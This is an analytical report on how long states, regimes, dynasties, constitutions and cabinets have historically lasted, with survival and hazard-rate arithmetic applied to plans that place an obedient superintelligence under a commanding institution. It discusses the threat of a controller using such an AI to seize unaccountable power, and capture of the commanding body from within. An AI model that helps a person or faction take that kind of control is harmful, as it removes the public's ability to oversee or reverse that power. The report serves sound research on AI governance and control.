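# How Long Ruling Institutions Last: Base Rates for States, Dynasties, Constitutions and Governing Bodies, and Their Use in Judging Plans for Command of a Superintelligence

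## What has to be forecast, and what counts as an institution's end

Historians and political scientists have collected the start and end dates of thousands of states, dynasties, constitutions and governments. These lists show how long each kind of institution tends to last and what share reach a given age. Scholars mostly use them to study the fall of empires or the fragility of democracies, but they are also relevant to the newer question of whether a single institution could stay in command of a very powerful AI for hundreds of years.

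Some plans for the future put an obedient superintelligence under a commanding institution. An obedient superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people that does what its rightful commander tells it, and the commanding institution is the person, body or government whose instructions it follows. Even if engineers can build such an AI and it never disobeys, the plan works only as long as the commanding institution lasts, so anyone judging the plan has to forecast how long that will be.

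### The plans at issue

GARP's *Who May Command* (2026), an essay from an association of risk managers, describes the command arrangement. In its account, authority starts with individual people, who have rights and give their consent. Lawful institutions pass it down to a clearly identified human commander, and the machine comes last, with a narrow mandate that people can observe and revoke. Every link above the machine is a familiar kind of political arrangement with a track record.

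The link in the chain of command directly above the superintelligence matters most. The online essay *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence can defeat any opposition. Its example is an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who heads the training programme for the first such system and decides to seize power. If the argument is right, a change of commander would be far more serious than an ordinary change of government, because nobody outside the office could reverse it.

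Plans differ in how long the command must last. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a somewhat superhuman AI that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what should come next. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number that Goertzel, an AI researcher, called somewhat arbitrary. The AI Nanny's designers would set its goals in advance, with a strong inhibition against changing them, so it would need a human authority mainly at the start. That authority could be one party that installed it without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments cooperating to an unusual degree. An obedient superintelligence would need a human authority throughout the 200 years.

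*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers institutions lasting millions of years or more, arguing that AI could remove most of what has ended institutions until now. It also makes a distinction that helps in judging plans for shorter periods. An institution may be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, if only those decisions can change its values. An obedient superintelligence would be in that position by design. Foreign armies and rivals might no longer threaten it, but a new commander, or the same commander with new intentions, could still turn it to any purpose.

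### From lifespans to odds

A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If 30 of 100 comparable councils lasted two centuries, the base rate for lasting two centuries is 30%. The cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are called the reference class, and the right choice is seldom obvious. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the political regimes of 197 countries, colonies and other territories. It counts 45 regimes in Bolivia and 43 in Mexico but only 7 in Sweden and 6 in Japan, with more than two centuries of data for each. A forecaster will therefore expect a new world council to last much longer if the reference class is Sweden and Japan than if it is Latin American republics. Widening the class adds cases that resemble the plan less closely, and no class includes a council that commanded a superintelligence.

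The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an existing institution will end. The survival function, S(t), is the share of institutions that still exist at age t. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) estimates S(t) for 168 empires by counting those that lasted at least t years and dividing by 168. The curve falls from 1 at age zero to 1/168 at the age the longest-lived empire reached.

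When the hazard is the same every year, a short formula links the two quantities. To reach age t, an institution must get through t years in a row, each with probability 1 − h, so its chance of doing so is 1 − h multiplied by itself t times. For a small h that is almost exactly

S(t) = exp(−ht),

and the mean lifespan is 1/h. Take a mean of 300 years, close to what Ciliberti found for empires. The hazard is then a third of one per cent a year, which sounds negligible. After 100 years 72% of such institutions survive, after 200 years 51%, after 500 years 19%, and after 1,000 years 3.6%. If the commander of a superintelligence were as durable as an average empire, a plan with Goertzel's 200-year term would have about the odds of a coin toss.

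The half-life is the age by which half of the institutions have ended. Under a constant hazard, it is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the mean, or 208 years in this example. It is shorter than the mean because a few very old institutions pull the average up. A given institution in this example has a 63% chance of ending before it reaches the 300-year mean.

A constant hazard also makes lifetimes memoryless, so 72% of institutions that have already lasted 1,000 years will last another century, the same share as among new ones. Ciliberti admits that this is unintuitive, since one would expect a centuries-old empire to have become more resilient, but answers that its neighbours compete for the same resources and adapt as well. We need data to tell whether real institutions behave this way. Their hazard may rise with age (ageing), or very long lives may be much more common than the formula predicts (a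 heavy tail), and over several centuries either difference would change the forecast considerably.

Nobody knows how long institutions that still exist will last, a problem statisticians call censoring. Leaving them out of the sample biases the average lifespan downwards, because long-lived institutions are the most likely to still exist. Treating their present age as final has the same effect. If the hazard, or yearly risk of ending, is constant, a better method is to estimate it by dividing the number of ends by the total years of observation across all the institutions. Those that still exist add to the years but not to the number of ends. Djuve and colleagues code these cases separately as "regime still exists".

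### Five units, and how scholars date their ends

This arithmetic assumes that observers agree on when an institution ended, but they often disagree, partly because they are tracking different units. At least five units can end separately.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that imposes rules on the population of a bounded territory and takes resources from it by force. Djuve and colleagues define a regime as the formal and informal rules by which a country selects its leaders and keeps them in power. A dynasty is a family that passes down the supreme office by inheritance. A constitution is the fundamental law, usually a single text. A governing body is the group that meets and decides, such as a cabinet, council or board. A king can lose the throne to a cousin while the state, the laws and the ministers remain, and a country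 can adopt a new constitution and keep its president.

MOROS is the largest collection of state lifespans, with more than 440 states from about 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp did not set a numerical threshold for an end. The dates follow rough agreement among experts and mark processes that may have taken decades. Where credible estimates differ, the dataset includes both the lowest and the highest. An end may be a full collapse of political and economic life, a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a new ruling family in China after a coup or a warlord's victory. Kemp has marked the Chinese cases so that users can find them, and concedes that separating real collapse from the replacement of one elite by another would make the dataset far more useful. Until someone separates them, the hazard calculated from MOROS combines different kinds of ending and overstates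 how often states were destroyed.

The rules for including a polity matter too. Kemp required an apparatus formally able to impose rules, authority that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than a single city, which excludes city-states and non-state polities. Kemp also weighed how far experts agreed, and dropped 30 further candidates because their statehood was unclear or their dates too uncertain, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, the Papal States, the Teutonic Order, Elam in ancient Iran, and the Venetian Empire. Elam and the Republic of Venice are among the longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's list of empires, at around 2,000 years and a little over 1,000. Kemp's reasons for omitting such cases may well be sound, but the omissions matter when judging a plan for a thousand years, because only a handful of entries lasted anywhere near that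 long.

Ciliberti's data, which come from an earlier economic study of empires and trade, count Rome and Byzantium as one long entity but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. The fall of the Roman republic is therefore an end in MOROS but not in Ciliberti's list, and within that list a change of ruling house counts as an end in China but not in Constantinople. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912. Counting the imperial office instead, and ignoring the periods of division, would give a single lifespan of more than 2,100 years. Ciliberti accepts that such choices are open to dispute but thinks they do little harm, because the statistical results are robust. That is a fair defence of the shape of a curve drawn through 168 cases, but it is less help to a planner, who needs to know what kind of event the curve describes.

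For regimes, the difficulty is deciding how large a change ends one. Djuve and colleagues look for a substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders. Lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 is too small a change, but extending the vote from men to everybody is large enough in a country with real elections. So was Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which in their data ended a regime that had begun in 1701. Their threshold is lower than the ones others use. The Autocratic Regimes Data Set, an established alternative, has a single Iranian regime from 1925 until the Shah's flight in 1979. Djuve and colleagues split those 54 years into three regimes of about 16, 12 and 25 years, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of August 1953. They count the coup because they judge that the elected prime minister it removed had held real power. Across the countries and years that both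 datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes and the alternative has 487.

Two people applying the same rules sometimes still disagree about when or how a regime ended. Djuve and colleagues had a second coder repeat the coding for six Latin American countries, mostly ones that looked especially hard. The second coder matched both the date and the manner of the end for 39 of 52 regimes, and the date alone for 5 more.

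### France since 1789

France shows how far the five units can come apart within one country.

France has not ended as a state. Djuve and colleagues treat it as one continuous polity from 1768 to 2016. A stricter observer might count the German occupation of 1940–44 as an end, and Kemp suggests that later versions of MOROS could count a prolonged loss of sovereignty as one. Someone following the Roman precedent would instead date an end to 1804, when Napoleon turned a republic into an empire.

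Djuve and colleagues record twelve regime breakdowns in France, and so thirteen regimes, the first of which predates the Revolution. They attribute four breakdowns to defeat in war, three to popular uprisings, three to changes that incumbents directed, one to a military coup and one to a self-coup, in which a sitting leader concentrates power in his own hands. Coursier's *Les régimes politiques en France de 1789 à aujourd’hui*, a handout for law students at Heidelberg, also counts thirteen regimes, five of them republics, but it starts in 1789, so the totals match partly by luck. Polity5's *France*, a country file from a project that scores governments from autocratic to democratic, has 22 dated periods since 1800. New periods begin in December 1965, with the first direct presidential election; in April 1969, when Charles de Gaulle resigned; and in March 1986, when a Socialist president had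 to appoint a prime minister from the right. Djuve and colleagues record no breakdown after January 1959.

Three houses have reigned in France since 1789, in five separate periods. The Bourbons fell in 1792, and Napoleon Bonaparte became emperor in 1804. The Bourbons returned after Napoleon's final defeat in 1815, according to Democracy Web. Their Orléans cousins replaced them in 1830 and fell in 1848, and Napoleon's nephew ruled as emperor from 1852 to 1870. Counting the Orléans as Bourbons gives a smaller number, and counting Napoleon's brief return in 1815 as a separate reign gives a larger one.

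Constitute's *France*, a page in a database of the world's constitutions, counts the present text as the country's fourteenth. France's Constitutional Council lists fifteen, excluding the law of 10 July 1940 by which parliament gave power to Marshal Pétain. Neither count includes amendments. Vie publique's *Les révisions de la Constitution de 1958* (2025), from the French government's information service, counts more than twenty amendments since 1958, and lawyers still call the result the constitution of 1958. An amendment in 1962 let voters, rather than an electoral college, choose the president. This changed the rule for selecting a leader, so a coder could reasonably have started a new regime in 1962 as well.

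Governing bodies were replaced most often. Polity5 counts 25 French governments between the liberation of Paris in 1944 and the army mutiny of 1958, none of which lasted longer than sixteen months.

Dividing ends by years of observation gives a rough hazard for each unit:

| Unit | Ends | Years observed | Ends per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 228 (1789–2016) | 0 |
| Regime | 12 | 228 (1789–2016) | 0.05 |
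| Constitution | 13 | 235 (1791–2026) | 0.06 |
| Dynasty | 5 | about 65 years of monarchy | 0.08 |
| Cabinet | about 25 | about 14 (1944–1958) | 1.8 |

The row for regimes also shows the effect of censoring. The twelve regimes that ended covered the 170 years from 1789 to January 1959, an average of 14 years each. Adding the years of the living Fifth Republic up to 2016 raises the estimate to 19. At that rate a regime would have about half of one per cent chance of lasting a century. But the rate was far from constant, since nine of the twelve breakdowns came between 1789 and 1870, about 11% a year, and only three have come since, about 2% a year. France is also a famously eventful case, so nobody should use its numbers to forecast anything else. The rows still show how much a planner's estimate depends on whether he counts the French state, which has no recorded failure in more than two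 centuries, or French regimes, which would have little chance of lasting a century.

### Four ends a planner might care about

Some changes are not failures. Goertzel's plan includes a transfer of control by year 200, and a commanding institution that holds elections will hand power to new people every few years. Djuve and colleagues likewise hold that a government's loss in a fair election does not end a democratic regime. The end event is whichever other change a forecaster decides to count as the end. For command of a superintelligence, there are four main candidates.

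The first is destruction, in which the commanding institution ceases to exist and no rightful successor is left to give orders. A planner who fears only this should consult the record of states, excluding entries that ended only in a change of form or ruling family. MOROS only partly allows this, because Kemp has marked the Chinese dynastic shifts but has not yet sorted the other entries by type of ending.

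Replacement is much more common. Another institution takes command, by force or by agreement, and the country continues. Records of regimes, constitutions and dynasties all measure this, each with its own threshold. A planner who would accept an orderly transfer to a lawful successor also needs to separate the ends by type. The fourteen categories used by Djuve and colleagues make this possible, distinguishing, for example, defeat in war from a liberalisation guided by the rulers. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020), the later journal version of the work, reports that coups and transformations guided by incumbents are the most common types.

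Capture from within leaves the names and offices in place while control passes to a faction or a single person. Italy is the classic case. King Victor Emmanuel III asked Mussolini to form a government in October 1922, and it at first worked under the same constitutional rules as its predecessor. In November 1923 parliament passed an electoral law that promised the largest party a majority of seats, even if it won only 25% of the vote. The kingdom and its king remained, so a list of states or dynasties would not include this change. Djuve and colleagues had to choose two dates for a gradual process, and they coded the months in between as a separate regime that ended in a self-coup.

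The last candidate is loss of the original purpose. Suppose the founders set up a council to keep the peace until humanity has voted on what should come next. The council might survive for 500 years under its own rules, with properly appointed members, and never hold the vote. None of the datasets above would record this as a failure. Evidence must come from studies of how churches, agencies and other long-lived bodies drift or decay while they still formally exist, which do not measure lifespan.

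The events of 1958 in France fall between these categories. On 13 May General Raoul Salan, who commanded the French forces in Algeria, led an army mutiny in Algiers and called for de Gaulle to take over the country. A similar revolt followed in Corsica on 24 May. Two days later the government resigned, and on 1 June the National Assembly voted 329 to 224 to install de Gaulle, whose new government then received special powers for six months. Polity5 dates the break to that vote. Djuve and colleagues date it to 8 January 1959, when the new constitution took effect, and classify it as a transition guided by the incumbents. Each formal step was lawful, but it took a mutiny to start the process. A superintelligence that obeyed the French government would have had to treat the June vote as either a valid handover or a surrender to mutineers. Its instructions and the planner's forecast would need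 the same rule for such cases.

The Qing, the last Chinese dynasty, shows how the definition of an end determines which events count as evidence. In a list of dynasties it has one end, the revolution that brought in the republic in 1912. Djuve and colleagues divide the years from 1722 to 1912 into eight regimes. Two of these were foreign occupations of Beijing, one of which lasted only twelve days. Others ended in palace politics. In 1861, two empresses removed the regents whom the court had appointed for a five-year-old emperor, and in 1898 the Empress Cixi had the reigning emperor detained. A planner worried about destruction would count the Qing as surviving the whole period, while one worried about capture would count a series of failures roughly a generation apart.

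Counting more kinds of event as an end can only raise the hazard. If the events are independent, their hazards add. Suppose, for illustration, that destruction has a hazard of 1 in 300 a year and capture 1 in 100. An institution then has a 51% chance of avoiding destruction for 200 years, but a 7% chance of avoiding both.

The choice also determines how much evidence is available. The record of states goes back about 5,000 years, but Djuve and colleagues' record of regimes covers little more than two centuries. A forecast of capture over 500 years therefore extends well beyond the period that anyone has measured in such detail.

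## How long states and empires have lasted

Estimates of the average lifespan of states and empires range from 155 to 326 years. Some researchers find that an old state is as likely to end as a new one, while others find that states become more fragile over their first two centuries.

### Two lists of empires with a constant hazard

Much of this work goes back to Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who measured the areas of past empires using maps from historical atlases and plotted how each one grew and shrank. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires: Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*, lists 20 empires and gives durations for 19. An empire's duration runs from when it first reaches 80% of its stable maximum area until it has fallen to 50% of that maximum. The stable maximum is set slightly below the peak so that brief conquests count for little. Two empires with the same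 heartland count as separate only if the gap between them lasted more than 30% as long as the first. Egypt's Old Kingdom lasted 500 years by this measure and the gap after it about 270, so the Middle Kingdom counts as a new empire.

The New Assyrian Empire lasted almost three centuries, from around 900 BCE until its enemies had destroyed it by 608 BCE. Under these rules, Taagepera gives it 80 years, because it came near its full size only around 700 BCE. The 19 durations average 226 years, but ten of the empires lasted 130 years or less. Elam, in ancient Iran, is listed at 1,000 years, and without it the average falls to 183. Taagepera suspected that Elam looks durable only because historians know so little about its breakdowns.

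Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) analysed 41 empires from Taagepera's data, covering 3000 BCE to 600 CE, and found that their lifetimes were roughly memoryless, with a mean of about 220 years. That is so close to 226 that Arbesman probably used durations of this kind rather than dates of founding and fall. The gamma and log-normal curves, which can both describe a hazard that starts low and then rises, fitted slightly better. This is weak evidence that empires become more likely to end as they age, because the gamma includes the memoryless curve as a special case and so can never fit worse.

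Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires and found a longer mean duration, 298 years, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. These figures closely match a memoryless distribution with the same mean, which would have a median of 207 years and a standard deviation of 298. Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and predicted survival curves. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the prediction were true, was 0.71. Researchers usually reject a prediction only when the p-value is below 0.05.

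That p-value is too high. The standard test assumes that the predicted curve was chosen without using the data, but Ciliberti took the 298-year mean from the same 168 empires, which shrinks the gap between the predicted and observed curves. To correct for this, one can simulate many samples of 168 memoryless lifetimes, fit a new mean to each sample, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. By a rough approximation, this lowers the p-value to about 0.5. The test still gives no reason to reject a constant hazard, but as Ciliberti notes, a high p-value does not prove that the hazard was constant.

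Another check is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is 1 for memoryless lifetimes and usually lower when the hazard rises with age. Ciliberti's data give 1.04. Without the two entries of around 2,000 years, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India, the mean drops to 277 years and the ratio to roughly 0.9. Removing the longest lives lowers the ratio in any sample, so the drop alone is not evidence of ageing. But the close match to 1 depends partly on these two entries, and one of them is the empire whose long life Taagepera doubted and which Kemp left out of MOROS, the dataset of state lifespans.

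### Evidence that states age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed high. The pattern appeared in both of its samples, 324 states from MOROS and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The team used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to see how the risk of death changes with age. The MOROS cases run from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. The team left out later states partly because they still exist and partly because modern states behave so differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article from Scheffer's university.

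States age more mildly than people do. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to a press release from Washington State University, so very few people live past 100. The risk to states stops rising, so a few can last much longer than the rest. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the team's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades over the first 200 years. If that holds for a newly founded world council, its early decades would be its safest.

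BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by members of the team, reports that the pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived, and when they used either the highest or the lowest credible dates for each state's beginning and end. Scheffer told Resource that states with different constitutional forms had almost the same chances of survival, but the sample stops in 1800 and so contains hardly any modern democracies.

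Scheffer and colleagues suggest four reasons why older states are at greater risk, though survival curves cannot show the cause. A state may exhaust the soil, forests or water that its people depend on. Its administration may become more complex, and so harder and more expensive to run. Growing inequality may increase resentment and conflict. Extractive institutions, which transfer income from most of the population to a small elite, may weaken support for the state. The BBC article adds fighting within the elite, and the spread of disease and conflict in crowded cities.

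A computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* simulates one of these ideas. In the model, as a state's population grows, the number of people who expect elite positions eventually exceeds the positions available, and the state breaks down. The first states on a large, thinly populated plain reach that point after around 500 years. Their successors start with more people and reach it in about 200, the age at which Scheffer and colleagues' curves level off. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest.

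There is also some direct evidence that societies lose resilience. According to the BBC article, the populations of the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo maize farmers of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. Both societies went through repeated crises, and the Pueblo cycles of growth and contraction lasted two centuries on average. Neither was a state like those in MOROS, and Scheffer acknowledged to Resource that comparable data do not exist for most premodern states.

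### Why the studies disagree about ageing

The simplest explanation is that the earlier samples were too small to show a rising hazard. Suppose a state's hazard climbs steadily from 0.1% a year at its foundation to 0.5% at age 200 and then stays there. The resulting survival curve differs from a constant-hazard curve with the same mean lifespan by at most 13 percentage points. If the hazard only doubles, from 0.2% to 0.4%, the largest difference is 7 points. To reject a constant hazard at the 5% level, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with the correction described above needs an observed difference of about 17 points with 41 cases, 8 points with 168 cases, and 6 points with 324 cases.

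Arbesman's analysis would therefore probably have missed even a fivefold rise. Ciliberti's would probably have detected one but could easily have missed a doubling. The p-value of 0.71 implies a gap of only about 5 points, so the list of 168 empires is evidence against steep ageing but not against mild ageing. A more sensitive test would help. *A survey of tests for exponentiality with application to historic data* (2018) covers tests for lifetimes whose mean is unknown. Some of these are designed for a narrower alternative, such as a hazard that rises with age, and can detect a pattern that a general-purpose test misses.

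The studies also measure duration from different starting points. Taagepera's counts from when an empire is close to full size, which for New Assyria was two centuries after its foundation. If young states are safer, this rule excludes much of the safe period, so the hazard will appear to rise less with age than it did.

MOROS may have the opposite bias. A conqueror's realm that broke up at his death is likely to fail its tests of statehood, which exclude rule that depended on one person's charisma. Leaving out short-lived states makes the hazard for young states look lower than it was, so the rise in the hazard with age may partly reflect which states historians chose to list. Ciliberti's list includes several entries that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom and the Third Reich. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the disagreement this explains. One test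 would be to drop every state that lasted less than, say, 30 years from both lists, count the survivors' ages from year 30, and compare the hazards again.

How an end is defined also matters. MOROS counts some changes of political form or ruling elite as ends, and these may become more likely with age even if destruction does not. Excluding dynasties only partly solves this problem. According to the University of Exeter, where some of the team work, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. A coder could record a reinvention at age 200 as either the end of a state or an event in the middle of its long life.

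Mixing regions cannot account for the rise in hazard with age. If half of all states have a constant hazard of 1% a year and the other half 0.25%, the average hazard starts at 0.63%. The fragile states tend to fall first, so after 200 years the average among the survivors is only 0.39%, even though no state has become stronger. Pooling unlike states therefore pushes the measured hazard down with age, which could hide real ageing in Ciliberti's data and would make the rise found by Scheffer and colleagues more impressive.

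The same effect could explain why their curve levels off, since the states that survive two centuries may come from sturdier regions. Ancient Chinese states and dynasties rarely lasted beyond about 300 years, according to Washington State University. This is slight evidence for that explanation, because it is what one would expect if their hazard kept rising. The university also reports a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China, so the rise does not come from one region.

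Agreement between MOROS and Seshat adds less support than agreement between independent datasets would. Kemp built MOROS partly from Seshat and from Taagepera's surveys, so some states, and probably some mistaken dates, appear in more than one study. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) urges caution about Taagepera's surveys, citing their entry for a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres.

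States probably became somewhat more vulnerable during their first two centuries, but we cannot yet tell from the lists how much of the rise is real. For a plan with a 200-year term, the size of the rise matters less than the choice of average. In the example of a fivefold rise, 55% of states reach 200 years, compared with 48% under a constant hazard with the same mean lifespan. At 500 years, survival is higher under the constant hazard, at 16% compared with 12%.

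### Why the averages differ

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives both the highest and the lowest average. Open Forum's review of the book, *Goliath’s curse*, reports that states of all kinds lasted 326 years on average, ranging from four years for the Later Han, a tenth-century Chinese dynasty, to a millennium for the Byzantine Empire. Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), reports an average of 155 years for what Kemp calls mega-empires. Peter Turchin, a scholar of historical cycles, has used that term for states of at least a million square kilometres.

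The table shows what each average would mean for a 200-year plan if the hazard were constant.

| Sample | Mean lifespan (years) | Share lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp's mega-empires | 155 | 28% |
| Arbesman's 41 empires | about 220 | 40% |
| Taagepera's 19 empires before 600 BCE | 226 | 41% |
| Ciliberti's 168 empires | 298 | 51% |
| Kemp's states of all kinds | 326 | 54% |

Much of the spread comes from the rules for dating. Taagepera left out an empire's growth and the last part of its decline, while Ciliberti and Kemp used approximate dates of beginning and end. New Assyria would count as 80 years under the first rule and almost 300 under the second. Decisions about continuity have a similar effect. Taagepera pointed out that if the Hyksos, foreign rulers who took over Egypt around 1650 BCE, had quickly become Egyptian, the Middle and New Kingdoms might count as one empire of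 record length. In a companion paper, *Size and Duration of Empires: Systematics of Size* (1978), Taagepera chose the larger or more durable entity when in doubt, ignoring "times of trouble" between periods of consolidation within roughly the same borders. A historian who counted each time of trouble as the end of a state would get a much lower average.

Some of the confusion is over whether the number is a mean, a median or something else. Ciliberti's median of 210 years and mean of 298 come from the same empires, and either could be reported as the typical lifespan. Resource's headline and Resilience both treat 200 years as the average. In Scheffer and colleagues' analysis, 200 years is the age at which the hazard stops rising, and the mean could be well above or below that. According to the BBC article, a separate study of historical crises did find that polities lasted 201 years on average,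 which has probably led people to confuse that age with the average lifespan.

The difference between 155 and 326 years depends on the kind of state. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* finds that very large empires do not last longer than other states, even though few neighbours can conquer them. Large simulated states face less danger from outside but are more likely to reach an internal crisis, and all of the largest ones end that way. The Mongol Empire, which covered around 24 million square kilometres, lasted 88 years. A council that commanded a superintelligence might have worldwide reach. If size is what makes states comparable, its planner should start from 155 years, which gives about half the chance of lasting two centuries that the 326-year average for all states gives.

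### State death since 1816

The studies of ageing stop at 1800 or rely mostly on older cases. For the modern period, political scientists track when each state on a list of sovereign states disappears. In *State Death*, Fazal (2008) found that half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that disappearances have been rare since 1945. If half were gone after 192 years, the average hazard was 0.36% a year and the mean lifespan was about 277 years, close to Ciliberti's figure for empires.

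That average combines two very different periods and is accurate for neither. If nearly all the deaths came before the end of the Second World War, the hazard until then was about 0.54% a year, at which 34% of states would survive 200 years. The rate since 1945 is much lower. The states that have disappeared since then include South Vietnam in 1975, East Germany in 1990 and Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992. Half a dozen such cases in very roughly 10,000 country-years would give a hazard of 0.06% a year, at which 89% of states would survive 200 years.

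A figure from Kemp's book appears to conflict with the figure of a half. Peace Magazine reports that 50 of 202 states have disappeared, 35 of them violently, and describes the 202 as existing in 1816. The 202 more likely includes every state that has existed since then, because the Correlates of War Project's standard list starts with only 23 states in 1816. If so, the two figures are compatible, because many of the 202 are former colonies that became independent after 1945. They have had less time to disappear and have existed in a safer period.

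The number of deaths also depends on which states are counted. For the early period, the Correlates of War Project counts a state only if it had at least half a million people and recognition by the great powers. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, describes searching British and French archives for treaties that showed recognition, which added some states and gave many others earlier starting dates. The more recent International System(s) Dataset includes many more non-Western states of the nineteenth century, which is why Stockholm University's *HCD codebook v1* (2023), the guide to a dataset of wars, uses it. European empires conquered many of these states, so a fuller list should show a higher death rate before 1914 and an even sharper fall afterwards.

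Changes inside each state are unlikely to explain such a quick fall, but relations between states did change. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against another state's territory, and nuclear weapons made war between the strongest powers far more dangerous. Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and international economic cooperation may also have a stabilising effect, and that it was unclear whether the 200-year pattern applies to today's states. But according to the University of Exeter, Scheffer also warned that the mechanisms that destabilised past societies are still relevant.

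The international setting could also make states less safe. According to Taagepera, every surviving empire west of China disappeared between 608 and 525 BCE under the impact of the Medes and Persians. Lydia, Babylon and Egypt all fell to Persia within about two decades. Their ages had little to do with it, and a hazard rate estimated from the preceding century would have been badly wrong. The tests of ageing treat each state's end as an independent event, but ends that cluster like this provide less information than the sample sizes suggest.

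The survivals of states since 1945 form a cluster, and the same caution applies to them. The period is also too short to show whether modern states become more likely to end as they get older. For premodern states that risk rose over the first two centuries, and no state founded since 1945 has reached even half that age.

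## How long dynasties and rulers have lasted

In most of these states one person ruled for life, so a dynasty lasted only if it survived a handover of power every generation or so. *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), by a political scientist who studies European monarchies, describes each royal death between 1000 and 1800 as the start of a period of insecurity that lasted until a new monarch was established.

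It is therefore a chain of successions, each of which can fail. If each succession has the same chance q of ending the dynasty, its chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − q)^n.

If q is 5% and reigns average 25 years, 500 years contain 20 successions, and 36% of dynasties last that long. The share would be 82% if q were 1%, and 4% if q were 15%. Shorter reigns also lower the share, because they bring more successions. With q at 5% and reigns of 12 years, 12% of dynasties reach 500 years. The mean lifespan is the average reign divided by q, which is 500 years in the first example.

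A reign of 25 years is fairly long. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) found median reigns of 24 to 27 years in the four regions of Europe since 1354, but it left out rulers who died before the age of 40.

### Chinese and Egyptian dynasties

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the time until a part breaks, to the durations of 31 Chinese and 28 Egyptian dynasties. Its shape parameter is 1 if the yearly risk of ending is constant and above 1 if that risk rises with age. The parameter was 1.423 for the Egyptian dynasties, which means a dynasty's yearly risk of ending roughly doubles between the ages of 20 and 100. For the Chinese dynasties it was 0.999, which means an almost constant risk.

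Chen and colleagues concluded that dynasties age much as materials do under stress. The Egyptian figure gives this some support, but the fit for the Chinese dynasties was almost exactly memoryless. The samples are also small. By the usual approximation, the standard error is about 0.2 for Egypt and 0.14 for China, so even the Egyptian figure is only two standard errors above 1. Pooling all 59 dynasties gave 1.150, which is compatible with no ageing.

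The 31 Chinese dynasties on this list lasted 98 years on average, with a median of 55, and only five reached 200 years. Under the fitted curves, a Chinese dynasty has a 0.6% chance of lasting 500 years and an Egyptian one has a 0.2% chance.

None of the 31 dynasties reached 300 years. The Qing came closest with 295, followed by the Tang with 289 and the Ming with 276. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that Chinese schoolchildren learn about this ceiling and that scholars have proposed countless explanations without agreeing on any. Chance may be enough to explain it, because if dynasties had the same risk of ending every year and lasted 98 years on average, fewer than 5% would pass 300 years, and there would be a 23% chance that none of the 31 did.

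The maximum length also depends on whether a divided dynasty is counted as one or two. Chen and colleagues list the Western and Eastern Han separately, and likewise the Northern and Southern Song, though the same family ruled in both periods of each dynasty. Counted as single dynasties, the Han lasted about 420 years, including an interruption by a usurper, and the Song lasted 319.

A broader list gives much shorter lifespans. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 states and other polities between 1046 BCE and 1911 CE. In its data, 35.7% of the rulers died unnaturally, a rate of 2.9 per 100 years of rule. These figures imply about 24,000 years of rule, or an average of 12 years per ruler and 54 per polity. Peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4% of the killings, and relatives and trusted ministers for most of the others.

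### Reigns in China and Rome

A plan that gives command to one person at a time also depends on how long individual rulers last. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that for Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, the chance of a reign ending in any given year did not depend on how long it had already lasted. The half-life was 10 years, which implies that reigns averaged 14 years, had a 7% chance of ending each year, and would reach 30 years in one case out of eight. Surprisingly, emperors who came to the throne old reigned as long as those who came to it young.

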